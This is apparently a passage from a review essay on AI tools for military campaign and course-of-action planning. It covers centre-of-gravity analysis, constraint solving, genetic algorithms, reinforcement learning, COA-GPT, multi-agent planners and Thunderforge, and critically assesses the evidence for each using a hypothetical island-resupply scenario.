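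*Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004) describes Disciple-COG, an early AI tool built entirely around the idea. Students at the US Army War College used it from 2001. It contained no language model. Experts taught it to break a task into smaller ones by posing a question, answering it and moving on to the next. It first listed candidates for the centre of gravity, such as a strong national leader. It then tested whether each candidate had the necessary capabilities, which for a leader included having protection, staying informed, communicating, having support and being irreplaceable. Finally, it looked for weaknesses in those capabilities.

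In a 2003 trial, thirteen officers in five teams trained copies of the tool on leaders from three conflicts. They then judged its reasoning on a new case, North Korea, and rated 98 per cent of the steps correct. This is impressive for software of the time, but it measures only how well the tool answered its own questions. The trial did not test whether looking for a centre of gravity was a good way to understand North Korea.

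Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that modern AI will have the same effect less visibly. Both teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College. They call centre-of-gravity analysis an Anglo-American tradition and contrast it mainly with two others:

- German thinking looks for the *Schwerpunkt*, the point of main effort. Commanders establish it by judgement as events develop, and subordinates have the freedom to act on the commander's intent.
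- Soviet thinking treats war as a large system. Success comes from coordinated pressure throughout the enemy's depth, with careful attention to supplies, force ratios and tempo.

On the island, a planner using centre-of-gravity analysis might identify the patrol-boat fleet as the source of the adversary's strength and look for the fleet's weak point, perhaps a fuel depot. A planner in the German tradition might keep ships and aircraft ready and let a local commander decide when to go. A Soviet-style plan might run ships, aircraft and port repairs together for the full 60 days, so that no single loss stopped the flow.

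Sookermany and Slensvik argue that AI fits the Anglo-American approach best because it is good at finding patterns, mapping networks and making predictions. Planners may then mistake the parts of a problem that a system can represent for the whole problem. In their teaching, Sookermany and Slensvik have also seen a "checklist effect", where a team completes every product in the process without understanding the situation. Student teams that followed the standard procedure tended to reach similar analyses and courses of action quickly. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on questions such as what kept the adversary fighting reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

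That classroom experience supports their point about templates more than the one about AI. They don't say how many teams there were, report any comparison of teams with and without AI, or show that the different conclusions were better. The argument also works better for one tradition than for the other. Software handles force ratios, fuel and schedules very well, so the Soviet approach should suit it, but the German reliance on judgement in the moment is much harder to put into a database. A language model can also describe all three traditions if a planner asks. The danger arises when nobody asks and the library contains only Western manuals.

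Marco Lyons reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in War on the Rocks' *Decline of Operational Art* (2025), the article Sookermany and Slensvik were responding to. Lyons was a planner on the American side in a 2022 Pentagon wargame about a future war with China over the Philippines, and his side lost decisively. He blames planners who scattered their forces and failed to connect their actions to the enemy's centre of gravity. He says they even confused decisive points, which give a force an advantage when it acts on them, with decision points, when a commander must choose. Lyons recommends AI for this kind of analysis. If his diagnosis is right, a tool that kept directing planners to the centre of gravity would have helped. But one participant's account of one wargame cannot show whether the planners used the framework badly or whether it was wrong for that enemy.

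In *Beyond Linear Planning*, the Finnish officers Liikola and Blomvall (2025) think AI could help planners rely less on fixed concepts. They suggest that groups of AI agents could track how an enemy's critical structures change, so staffs would no longer have to pick one centre of gravity at the start. They add that AI used mainly to reduce and simplify data could bring back the rigid planning they want to escape. Their argument is theoretical and has no experiment to support it. Like the Norwegians, they think the result depends on how a staff sets up its tools.

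Using AI to write doctrine could also create a feedback loop. DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine* reports that Army doctrine writers now use generative AI. If models influence the wording of the manuals and other models then draw on those manuals, patterns introduced by AI could start to look like independent military wisdom. The Army's writers recognise that the technology has flaws, and no evidence so far shows that such a loop has occurred.

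### Coherent text and unmade choices

A draft can use suitable doctrine and fill every heading without ranking the competing objectives, which Denzel considers the main decision. In his experience at US Forces Japan, a model asked for a plan tends to return evenly weighted objectives, parallel lines of effort and a full list of tasks. The draft looks finished, so a staff may present it before anyone has set a priority.

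For the island, a model might write: "Sustain the population while preserving freedom of navigation, avoiding escalation and maintaining readiness elsewhere." Each goal is reasonable, but the goals can conflict, and a planner still would not know whether to take frigates from another coast or whether the allies would accept a smaller delivery to avoid a clash at sea. A major who had to write the statement by hand might have noticed the conflict. Denzel similarly argues that older, slower methods forced planners to dwell on complicated issues.

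He argues that AI makes adequate work easier to produce and real insight harder to produce by comparison. He says he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. In his view, better prompts and data will not solve this, because the data does not contain the priority and someone with authority has to set it.

However, his own example also shows AI exposing the conflict. US Forces Japan has military, diplomatic and alliance duties that answer to different authorities. Working mainly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet through Maven, its planners asked for several descriptions of the command's purpose. Each was tidy but failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above the others. After several failed, the planners stopped looking for a single description and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its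 own missions and priorities.

Drafting several versions by hand might have taken too long, so the model's speed was an advantage. Denzel therefore recommends that staffs show commanders several coherent framings and point out where each one fails. His evidence is one participant's account of one headquarters, with no parallel staff working without AI. It also comes from planners who were looking for the flaws. A staff with an hour left before its briefing could use the same model to produce one polished page and consider no alternatives.

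### The model as a partner in questioning

Jensen and Tadross (2023) made the optimistic case earlier, in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*. They argued that a model could help planners ask better questions, provided officers learned to interrogate its answers. Jensen taught at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, and Tadross worked for Scale AI. A volunteer team from the company adapted one of the school's exercises, in which students had to deter an adversary across a region without going to war. The team built an experimental model called Hermes and loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence.

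The designers recorded the students' questions, many of which concerned economic links, election dates and infrastructure, including China's Belt and Road investments. Students also asked what a joint blockade was and how a particular country used its diesel submarines. Hermes handled such questions well because its library included the adversary's doctrine. A tool's reliance on its library can therefore help planners understand someone else's concepts if the library contains the right texts, although it can also trap them in their own.

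The exercise was about competition short of war, so students would probably have asked about economics and politics anyway. No other group did the exercise without Hermes, and Jensen and Tadross present it only as an illustration of what might be possible. They also warn that untrained users who rely solely on a model risk confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. For example, a planner who has already settled on a convoy could ask many good questions about convoys without considering the alternatives.

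Later experience with Scale AI's products was mixed. Wilcox and Pfaff report that in a weeklong Army War College wargame in May 2025, the company's Donovan system guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason reliably about geography. Software can avoid such guesses by passing calculations to a separate program. Neither weakness is strong evidence that a model can't suggest useful questions.

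In the Hermes exercise, students asked questions and the model answered them. An American brigade later reversed the roles during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its executive officer had an AI tool generate pointed questions for the staff and took them into a planning meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Three officers from the 101st Airborne Division described the rotation in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, and called generating questions its most underappreciated use of AI.

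The staff used the AI tool to extract tasks and limits from the division's order and to draft parts of the mission analysis, but kept it away from other work. The plans officer developed the courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer. The staff also caught well-written errors in the tool's output, including invented names for control measures and travel times that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes.

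Errors do much less harm in questions than in orders. If a tool generates twenty questions and fifteen are useless, the staff loses a few minutes but still gets five useful questions. One wrong travel time in an order can send a unit to the wrong place at the wrong moment. So a model could ask useful questions even though the models in *MA-Bench* did worst at identifying what the commander needed to know. An officer at Fort Polk chose when to use the tool and took the results to people who could judge them.

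The brigade's experience is limited evidence for campaign planning because the officers do not report how many of the questions changed the plan, and their examples test an existing plan. Asking what happens if an attack succeeds early is different from asking whether to attack. In the island case, asking "What if the convoy arrives a day late?" would improve the convoy plan but would not lead planners to reconsider the airlift or the corridor.

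The Army already has a method for asking the larger kind of question. Fonseca (2023) explains in *Using the Army Design Methodology Process to Frame Problems* that Army design methodology has commanders and staffs describe the environment, define the problem, and revise both as their understanding changes. Hochfellner proposes compulsory periods of reflection when officers train with AI, to reduce automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. Both take time. Faster drafting could provide it, unless commanders use the time saved to demand faster plans.

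Each of the island's planners could write one sentence describing the problem before seeing the model's version. This would reduce anchoring, the pull of the first proposal on later judgement. They could then ask the model how the island might last 60 days if no ship could sail. An answer would have to account for the flour in the warehouses, the crews who can land on the short runway, and the diplomat's cable about food and medicine. If the model had no information about these, the planners would at least know what to look for next.

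## Generating courses of action by search and optimisation

Once a staff has stated its problem, it can hand part of the next step, developing courses of action, to software that treats planning as a search through combinations. This approach is decades older than language models. The staff lists the choices that make up a plan, sets the constraints, and supplies a formula that gives every plan a score. The program then looks for a plan with a high score. The general form is:

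*maximise f(x) over all plans x in X, subject to limits on forces, time, fuel and distance*

Here *x* is one plan, *X* is the set of all plans that the listed choices can make, and *f(x)* is the score.

Suppose the island's planners have settled on a convoy and need to schedule six groups of freighters. Each group can take one of four sea routes in one of five time windows. That gives each group 20 options, so there are 20^6, or 64 million, possible plans. A plan's score might be the tonnes landed minus a penalty for expected losses. A staff that took ten minutes to wargame each plan would need more than 1,200 years to wargame them all, and a seventh group of freighters would multiply the work by twenty.

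### Constraint solving and exact optimisation

A constraint solver starts by removing plans that cannot work. Suppose the smaller port can receive at most two groups in each window. Once the program has assigned two groups to that port's first window, it deletes that option for the other four. This rule cuts the 64 million plans to about 33 million.

Exact optimisation also discards plans that would work but score badly. The standard technique, branch and bound, fixes one group's route and window at a time. At each stage the program calculates an upper limit on the score that any completed version of the plan could reach, for instance by ignoring some constraints. If that limit is below the score of a plan already found, the program drops the whole branch, meaning every plan that shares the choices fixed so far. With two groups fixed, a single calculation can eliminate 160,000 plans. When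 no branches remain, the program has proved that no plan meeting the constraints scores higher than the best one it has found.

A solver can also prove that no plan can meet the constraints. If the planners require 1,000 tonnes a day through a port that can unload 600, the solver will report that the problem has no solution, and many solvers can identify which constraints conflict. The staff then has good reason to reopen its mission analysis.

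A single best route is easy for an enemy to ambush. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) treats supply routing as a game in which Blue picks a route and Red, with a limited budget, picks road segments to attack. The program starts with a few routes and a few attacks, and calculates the best probability for each side to assign to each of its options. It then finds the best route against Red's current mix of attacks and the most damaging attack against Blue's current mix of routes. It adds both to the game and repeats the process until neither side can gain much by changing its mix. Blue ends up with several routes and a probability for each, and uses those probabilities to draw one at random.

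The US Office of Naval Research funded the work and supplied two of the three test scenarios. On a road map of southern California with 28,316 segments, a vehicle on the fastest route got past the strongest Red about 3 per cent of the time. A fixed route chosen with Red in mind raised that to 10 per cent, and the random mix of routes raised it to 70 per cent. On a larger map with more bottlenecks, the mix succeeded only 29 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for the fastest route. These percentages depend on assumed odds, such as a one-in-two chance that an attack on a bridge stops the vehicle. They also depend on judging the enemy correctly. On the first map, a mix designed for the weakest Red succeeded only 38 per cent of the time against the strongest.

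### Genetic algorithms

Exact methods can become too slow as a problem grows. *Optimal routing and transmission strategies for UAV reconnaissance missions with detection threats* (2024) describes an exact program that found the best drone routes but soon took too long for practical use. The researchers turned to a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of plans by breeding them. For the convoy, it would work like this:

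1. Generate 100 random plans, each a list of six routes and windows.
2. Score every plan and discard the worst.
3. Pair up survivors and combine them. A child might take the first three groups' assignments from one parent and the last three from the other.
4. Occasionally change one assignment at random, which is called mutation.
5. Remove or repair children that break a constraint, then return to the second step.

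After 300 rounds the program would have scored about 30,000 plans, less than 0.05 per cent of the total. It can succeed with so few because part of a good plan, such as three well-timed sailings, often remains good in a new combination. But it cannot prove that it has found the best plan. If every plan breaks a constraint, a version that only penalises violations will still return the least bad one.

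Hayes and Schlabach's *FOX-GA* (1998) describes an early example, supported by the US Army, that planned attacks by a mechanised infantry brigade. It encoded each plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros representing ten features, such as the formation of the battalions and the use of a reserve. This allowed about 45 billion valid plans. The program ran each plan it tested against six scripted enemy plans in a deliberately crude simulation and averaged the results, so a plan that did fairly well against all six could score higher than one that did very well against only one. It assessed 3,000 plans a minute, while a staff needed 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one plan against one enemy plan. At the program's speed, checking all 45 billion plans would still have taken 28 years.

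The officer saw the best 10 to 20 plans, chose three to five to develop, and could change settings such as the acceptable risk and rerun the program. Military users liked early demonstrations, but Hayes and Schlabach had not yet run their detailed user evaluation. The paper therefore shows that the search worked by its own criteria, but gives little evidence about whether staffs planned better with it.

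*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that uses a similar method. The program places up to 16 platoons at 14 locations to stop an enemy advance, which allows about two quintillion arrangements. It keeps the best 256 it has found and creates new ones by combining existing arrangements or moving one platoon. With ten platoons, it tests about 4,500 arrangements in under eight minutes. The simulation leaves out weather and terrain, and the enemy keeps to its planned roads whatever happens.

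Both tools are for planning battles, but "troops-to-tasks" analysis, in which a staff decides who should do what, where and when across an operation, is closer to campaign planning. *Using a genetic algorithm to solve the troops-to-tasks problem* describes a program that Norwegian military staff requested because they usually do this work by hand. TOPFAS, NATO's operational planning software, had no optimisation module for it.

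### Reinforcement learning

The convoy schedule in these examples is complete before the first ship sails. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on the current situation. The program starts by acting almost at random in a simulation. It receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

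In the island example, the situation would include the cargo waiting, the ships still afloat and the last known positions of the patrol boats. An action might be to send a group of ships south or hold it in port, and the reward might be the tonnes landed minus a penalty for each ship lost. After many simulated campaigns, the policy might learn to hold ships back while the patrol boats gather. A record of its actions in one simulated campaign can then serve as a draft course of action.

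A policy learns whatever its reward encourages. In *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations*, Poddar, Esfahani and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to order tasks so as to meet their deadlines. Their reward was 1 − e^(0.1*n*), where *n* is the number of missed deadlines. The penalty is about 0.1 for one missed deadline, 1.7 for ten and 6.4 for twenty. The policy therefore learns to avoid missing many deadlines but to tolerate missing one or two. This reward would be unsuitable if a single missed delivery could do serious harm, as with the island's insulin.

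Once trained, the policy took 0.12 seconds on average to sequence 100 tasks shared between two agents, compared with 48 seconds for an exact solver. Across all the tests, it came within about 4 per cent of the solver's results.

A real operation offers far more possible actions than this, because many units can each do many things at any moment. Charles River Analytics, an American company, tries to shrink the problem with a neuro-symbolic method, which combines neural networks with explicit terms and rules that people can read. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) describes a small programming language whose terms stand for observations and actions, from which the learner builds its policy. For a convoy, it might choose "escort group three to port", while an ordinary learner would have to work out every turn of every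 ship.

The researchers tested the method on standard control problems and on StarCraft II, a strategy video game that they extended with naval and support functions. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) compares a language model with reinforcement learning in a military version of the same game. Harradon and colleagues report that their simplified model ran about 10,000 times faster than real time and that people could interpret the resulting plans. Speed and interpretability are advantages, but success in a video game is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a 60-day supply operation.

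The work belongs to a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Charles River Analytics says its contracts were worth $4 million for the first phase and $9.9 million for the second. DARPA's *SCEPTER* page describes a search for "novel and surprising" courses of action at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. At the slower rate, simulating the island's 60 days would take under nine minutes. Detailed simulators and human reviewers then check a few of the best plans. This is sensible because a plan can score well only because the fast model leaves something out.

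The number of candidates is growing too. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025) describes a related project on judging plans, in which contractors are expected to receive 100,000 or more generated courses of action. No staff can read that many, so the score largely determines which ones a human sees.

### Why the best plans look alike

If the island's planners asked for the three highest-scoring convoy schedules, they would probably get three nearly identical ones. Every schedule has 114 neighbours that differ from it in one group's assignment, since each of the six groups has 19 other choices. Suppose the best schedule scores 100 and many of these changes lower the score by only half a point. Those neighbours would all rank above a schedule that uses a different route and scores 94. The top three would fail the staff's test that courses of action be distinguishable, even though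 the program had ranked them correctly.

Breeding makes this worse, because copies of a successful plan spread through the population. Hayes and Schlabach dealt with this by sorting plans into "niches" according to how the battalions lined up along the possible lines of advance. When two parents produced two children, the program kept the best of the four and then the best remaining plan from a different niche. Military experts defined the niches in advance, so plans the program treated as different would also look different to an officer.

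In a comparison, FOX-GA returned plans from 23 niches, while a simpler search that repeatedly improved random plans covered 45. FOX-GA's plans were better within each niche, and Hayes and Schlabach preferred fewer, stronger options. All the plans from both searches were still ways for the brigade to attack.

Schubert and colleagues' program groups similar arrangements after the search has run and shows the best one from each group. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, but only two contained an arrangement that stopped the enemy. The best plans can therefore lack variety because few kinds of plan work, and a tool required to show three very different options here would have had to include a losing one.

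Another method is to reward difference in the score itself. A simple version is:

*f(x) + λ · d(x)*

Here *d(x)* is the number of freighter groups whose route differs from the one in the most similar plan already chosen, and λ is the number of points added for each difference. Suppose the first plan sends all six groups through the northern strait and scores 100. A near-copy that changes one sailing time scores 99.5 and gets no added points. A plan that sends all six groups south scores 94 and gets 6λ added points. The southern plan's total is 97 at λ = 0.5, so the near-copy is chosen next, but at λ = 1 its total rises to 100 and it is chosen instead.

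Someone has to choose λ and decide what counts as different. If *d* counted sailing times as well as routes, six new times on the northern route would count as much as six new routes. Poddar and colleagues measure difference by which agent does which task. Their genetic algorithm gave equal weight to difference and to the match between agents and tasks, and produced a pool of 20 plans about 10 per cent more diverse than the best random pool. When they blocked up to 5 per cent of the connections between tasks, at least one of the 20 plans still worked.

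*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) ranks plans by a weighted score. The score adds quality (weighted 0.45), agreement with doctrine (0.25) and diversity (0.10), then subtracts the strength of the enemy's best reply (0.20). In a separate test on 50 invented scenarios, the friendly side's simulated win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent when the enemy could choose from eight replies instead of having only one. A plan's rank can therefore depend heavily on how thoroughly the program searched for a counter to it.

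Energy planners often avoid choosing λ by using "modelling to generate alternatives". As *ORACLE* (2025) explains, the program first finds the best score and accepts any plan within a small margin of it. It then searches the accepted plans using other objectives, such as minimising the use of one resource. *DiversiTree* (2022) adds a preference for varied plans to branch and bound, and produced sets of plans up to 190 per cent more diverse than those from known methods.

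The main argument for accepting a slightly lower score is that no score includes everything a commander cares about. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, illustrate this with an invented problem that has two goals, only one of which is scored. The plan with the best score achieves 100 on the scored goal and 1 on the other, while another plan achieves 99 and 100. Real trade-offs will rarely be so favourable, but a convoy schedule that lands 1 per cent less cargo might still free two frigates for another coast, and a program that counted only cargo would rank it lower. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) adds that searching near the best score makes it more likely that some plan will serve an unstated goal, but does not guarantee it.

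### What the search can never return

All of these methods choose *x* from *X*. In the convoy problem, *X* contains four sea routes and five time windows for each group of freighters. The negotiated relief corridor, the airlift and the port repair are not in *X*, so the methods cannot score or propose them, even with a faster computer or a larger λ.

A search can still surprise the people who wrote the list of allowed actions. If a group of freighters may sail empty, the program might find that an empty group draws the patrol boats away from a loaded one. Planners may never have thought of using a decoy, but it only combines actions they had already allowed. The neuro-symbolic language has the same limit, since a policy written in it cannot include negotiating if the language has no term for it.

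In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a system in which a language model extracts the tasks from a higher headquarters' order, other models map the terrain and the enemy, and a generator develops courses of action (CoA) for an AI wargame to compare. They claim that, given data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, current AI can generate "all possible CoA options". Their example is a battalion that has to take a hill and a road, where such a list might cover most of what matters. But they leave strategy out of their system because it involves diplomacy and politics, so for the island, "all possible" would mean all the military options that fit the data.

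Changing how a problem is framed can fail to affect the search. Vidra and colleagues' benchmark included a setting for how a scenario was framed, but changing it made no difference to the plans because the program stored the setting as a label and never used it. They fixed this by letting the frame change the objective and, in some cases, add a category of action. A staff could make the same mistake by rewriting its problem statement from "get a convoy through" to "keep the island supplied" and then running the optimiser with the old list of actions.

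Adding one more route for each group would raise the number of schedules from 64 million to 244 million, so designers have a reason to leave options that seem unlikely off the list. But DARPA welcomes models of diplomatic, economic and information effects in its project on judging plans, so future tools may consider more than the movement of forces.

Planners could add the corridor to the island's list as an action called "ask for passage", but the program would need the probability that the adversary would agree. Suppose sailing the convoy scores 60, an agreed corridor scores 90, and a refusal scores 20 because the island has lost time. The corridor's expected score is 20 + 70*p*, where *p* is the chance of agreement, so the program will recommend asking if *p* is above 57 per cent and sailing if it is below. The program cannot work out *p* from shipping data, and it will recommend sailing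 if a diplomat guesses 50 per cent but asking if the guess is 65.

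## Generating courses of action with language models

An optimiser can only build plans from its list of allowed choices, but a language model doesn't need a list. If the island's planners ask one how to supply the island for 60 days, it can suggest negotiating the relief corridor even though nobody has defined "negotiate" as a variable. It can also read the higher headquarters' order as ordinary prose. But a language model lacks the optimiser's guarantees, and can write a fluent convoy plan for a port that can't receive the ships. Designers therefore add instructions, checks and other programs meant to keep its plans feasible.

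### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT at the US Army Research Laboratory and published its full instructions, so readers can follow a plan from start to finish. They used two OpenAI models from late 2023, one for text alone and one that could also read images, rather than training a new model. They put all the information the models needed into the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

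The test mission, Operation TigerClaw, sent an American task force across a river to seize an objective on the far side. The prompt contained:

- the mission, in one sentence
- the terrain, described as a river running north to south with four bridges, each with a name and map coordinates
- a list of every unit on both sides, with its number, type and position
- a few sentences of doctrine, naming six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones
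- in some runs, a satellite image with the units marked on it

The model had to answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Each course of action needed a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that American staffs apply. The same model therefore wrote both the plan and its justification, and a language model can produce a fluent justification for a bad plan.

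The commands covered much less than the doctrine. A unit could move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or it could engage a particular enemy unit. The prompt mentioned area defence and retrograde, the Army's word for withdrawal, but the game had no command for holding ground or for moving without a fight. Because the game could execute only commands it recognised, the language model was limited to a fixed list, as an optimiser is.

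The output template, which goes into every request, also contained mistakes. One of its two sample commands was missing from the list of permitted commands, and the other had the wrong unit's number. A model that copied the second command would send an order to the wrong unit.

A program then drew the model's plan on a map, with arrows for movements and attacks. The commander could ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model would rewrite the plan. Drafting took seconds, and the whole exchange took a few minutes.

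In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the same two pieces of feedback on every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to assign the scouts to the northern bridge and send everything else except the aviation, in two groups, towards the enemy's artillery.

The researchers ran the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II with units altered to resemble tanks, infantry and artillery. Sixteen friendly units faced seventeen enemy units, which mostly defended fixed positions at the crossings. The friendly side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points each time one of its own units retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times.

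With text alone and no feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier reinforcement-learning programs, including one that was trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Before feedback, the version that also used a satellite image only matched the earlier programs. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score over 15 plays of the mission.

The human could give new orders throughout the battle, whereas each of COA-GPT's units followed a single order. Goecks and Waytowich think this may explain why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the human or the other programs. The scores understate some of these losses, because a unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge, which cancelled the 10 points deducted if it was later lost. Much of the final plan also came from the feedback, since the second instruction alone told most of the force where to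 go. The result without feedback is better evidence of what the model could do. It was impressive for 2023, though the enemy was easy to plan against because it mostly stayed in place.

Gallitelli (2025), who used COA-GPT as a case study in a Marine Corps University journal, lists overfitting among the risks of such systems. An overfitted system does well on the cases its designers worked with and badly on new ones. COA-GPT's underlying models were not trained on TigerClaw, but the researchers wrote the feedback for that one battle, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere.

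The laboratory has since turned COA-GPT into a platform for experiments. In July 2026 it took the platform to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment. According to an Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, leaders can now show AI agents what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap parts of the system without rebuilding it. The article suggests that planning could take seconds instead of hours or days, but it reports no results from the exercise. Most of the laboratory's next questions are about people, such as how generative AI changes the duties of a planning staff and which mental skills planners will need most.

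### Dividing the work among agents

The 2024 version of COA-GPT used one model to interpret the mission, devise a plan and write it out in a single answer. Newer designs often give these jobs to separate agents. One agent turns the commander's intent into tasks and limits, another drafts a plan, a critic looks for weaknesses, and a checker sends back any plan that breaks a fixed rule. The agents may all run on the same model with different instructions. Some designs model their agents on staff roles. In the Army staff college experiment described by Small Wars Journal, the agent that combined the others' work had a role like an executive officer's.

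In the island example, the first agent might record the need for 1,000 tonnes a day for 60 days, with the first cargo leaving within nine days. The drafting agent proposes 600 tonnes a day by sea and 400 by air, using four aircraft. The critic flags the risk that patrol boats could close the strait for a week. The checker calculates that four aircraft, each making two 40-tonne flights a day, carry 320 tonnes a day. The plan is therefore 80 tonnes short every day, or 4,800 tonnes over the whole period. The drafting agent receives that figure and adds a fifth aircraft.

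Each agent has a smaller job than a single model would, and specific feedback such as "80 tonnes short" is much easier to act on than a general request for a better plan. But a mistake by the first agent affects all the others. If it records the task as "escort the convoy", every later agent will plan for a convoy. A critic that runs on the same model as the drafting agent may also miss the same problems.

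In *IFPV* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China measured how much such a division of labour helps in simulated air raids, where bombers and fighters attack a command centre behind several layers of air defence. An agent called Pathfinder proposes routes. Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration, and Planner gives the aircraft timed actions. Validator, a set of ordinary rules, then checks details such as ammunition and timing, and sends violations back to Planner for repair.

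The baseline was a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The researchers also tried removing one agent at a time.

| Planning system | Successful raids | Average aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, one step | 72% | 2.28 |
| Team without Pathfinder | 65% | 2.41 |
| Team without Planner | 73% | 1.97 |
| Team without Analyst | 77% | 1.43 |
| Full team | 86% | 1.33 |

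The full team outperformed the single model by 14 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues report as a 19.4 per cent relative improvement. They also report a 41.7 per cent cut in "operational cost", which counts only aircraft lost. Without Pathfinder, the agent that worked out the routes, the team did worse than the single model. Extra agents therefore did not help by themselves, and most of the benefit depended on Pathfinder.

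All the runs in the table used a simple opponent. In another comparison, the researchers used an opponent that predicted where the aircraft would go. Against it, the full team succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3 per cent for plans by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Gemini's plans lost slightly fewer aircraft per raid than the team's (0.75 versus 0.84). The team's large reduction in aircraft losses therefore depended on which single model it was compared with.

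Each raid lasted at most 20 simulated seconds on a flat map, with one target and the decision to attack it already made. These simulations are enough to show that specialised agents and rule checks can make a plan easier to execute, but a campaign planner would still have to decide whether to raid the island and which target to attack.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the main American attempt to use such agents for campaign planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI the prototype contract. Scale AI provides the agents, Microsoft provides language models, and Anduril provides Lattice, its modelling and simulation software. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command, whose main concern is China, and European Command, which has long focused on Russia.

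DIU had asked for software that could summarise large amounts of planning information, find patterns in it, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), DIU expected the two commands to use the system to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and make strategic assessments. If the prototype did well, other commands would get it too.

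Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes staff officers spending hundreds of hours collecting facts such as port capacities, bridge loads and stocks of spare parts from ageing systems that do not work together. The island planners' missing crane report is an example of the same problem.

The fullest account of how Thunderforge works is *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) by Scale AI, the company that sells the system. Scale AI describes three layers. A planner types a request in ordinary language, agents turn it into instructions for simulation programs, and the simulators do the calculations. The agents then summarise the results and can start more runs with different variables. One of the first simulators in the system is DARPA's SAFE-SiM, which models operations from the seabed to space faster than real time.

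Specialists currently have to set up such models and interpret the results, and a run can take days. Scale AI says modelling is often the first step staffs drop when a crisis leaves them short of time. If agents can operate the simulators reliably, a planning group could test courses of action that it would otherwise have to present untested, which would be a substantial improvement even if the agents suggested nothing original.

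Scale AI's larger claims need more caution. The company promises in its paper that fully developed agentic systems will "deliver every option", but a system might run 100,000 versions of the island convoy, with different ships, routes and escorts, without considering any alternative to a convoy.

The company is more careful about what exists now, and describes plans that update themselves from live sensor data as "not yet a capability". *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) also describes the overnight simulation of thousands of scenarios in the future tense. Tadross and Jonker work for Scale AI and were writing ten months after the contract.

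In its first known use in an exercise, Thunderforge seems to have served mainly to critique plans, a more modest role than the sales material suggested. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry 2025, its annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was using language models to assess courses of action. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that the command tested parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, probably the same event. The report says the agents examine war plans from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed.

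By October 2026 the system was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook. The item says agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks, and it repeats the 36 per cent time saving advertised in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon raised its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. That agreement covers data analysis and decision support in general, so it shows demand for Scale AI's products but not whether Thunderforge produces good plans. In a separate paper on AI wargaming, Scale AI complains of "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence".

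Thunderforge may also have to compete with two new Pentagon projects, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes Ender's Foundry as a way to speed up simulation with AI. Thunderforge already combines agents with simulators, and it is unclear how the three projects will fit together.

### Typical faults in the plans

Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge for DIU, gives the example of a bad plan that reads convincingly but sends a warship through Australia. He says such plans seem thoughtful until someone examines the reasoning and finds it incoherent.

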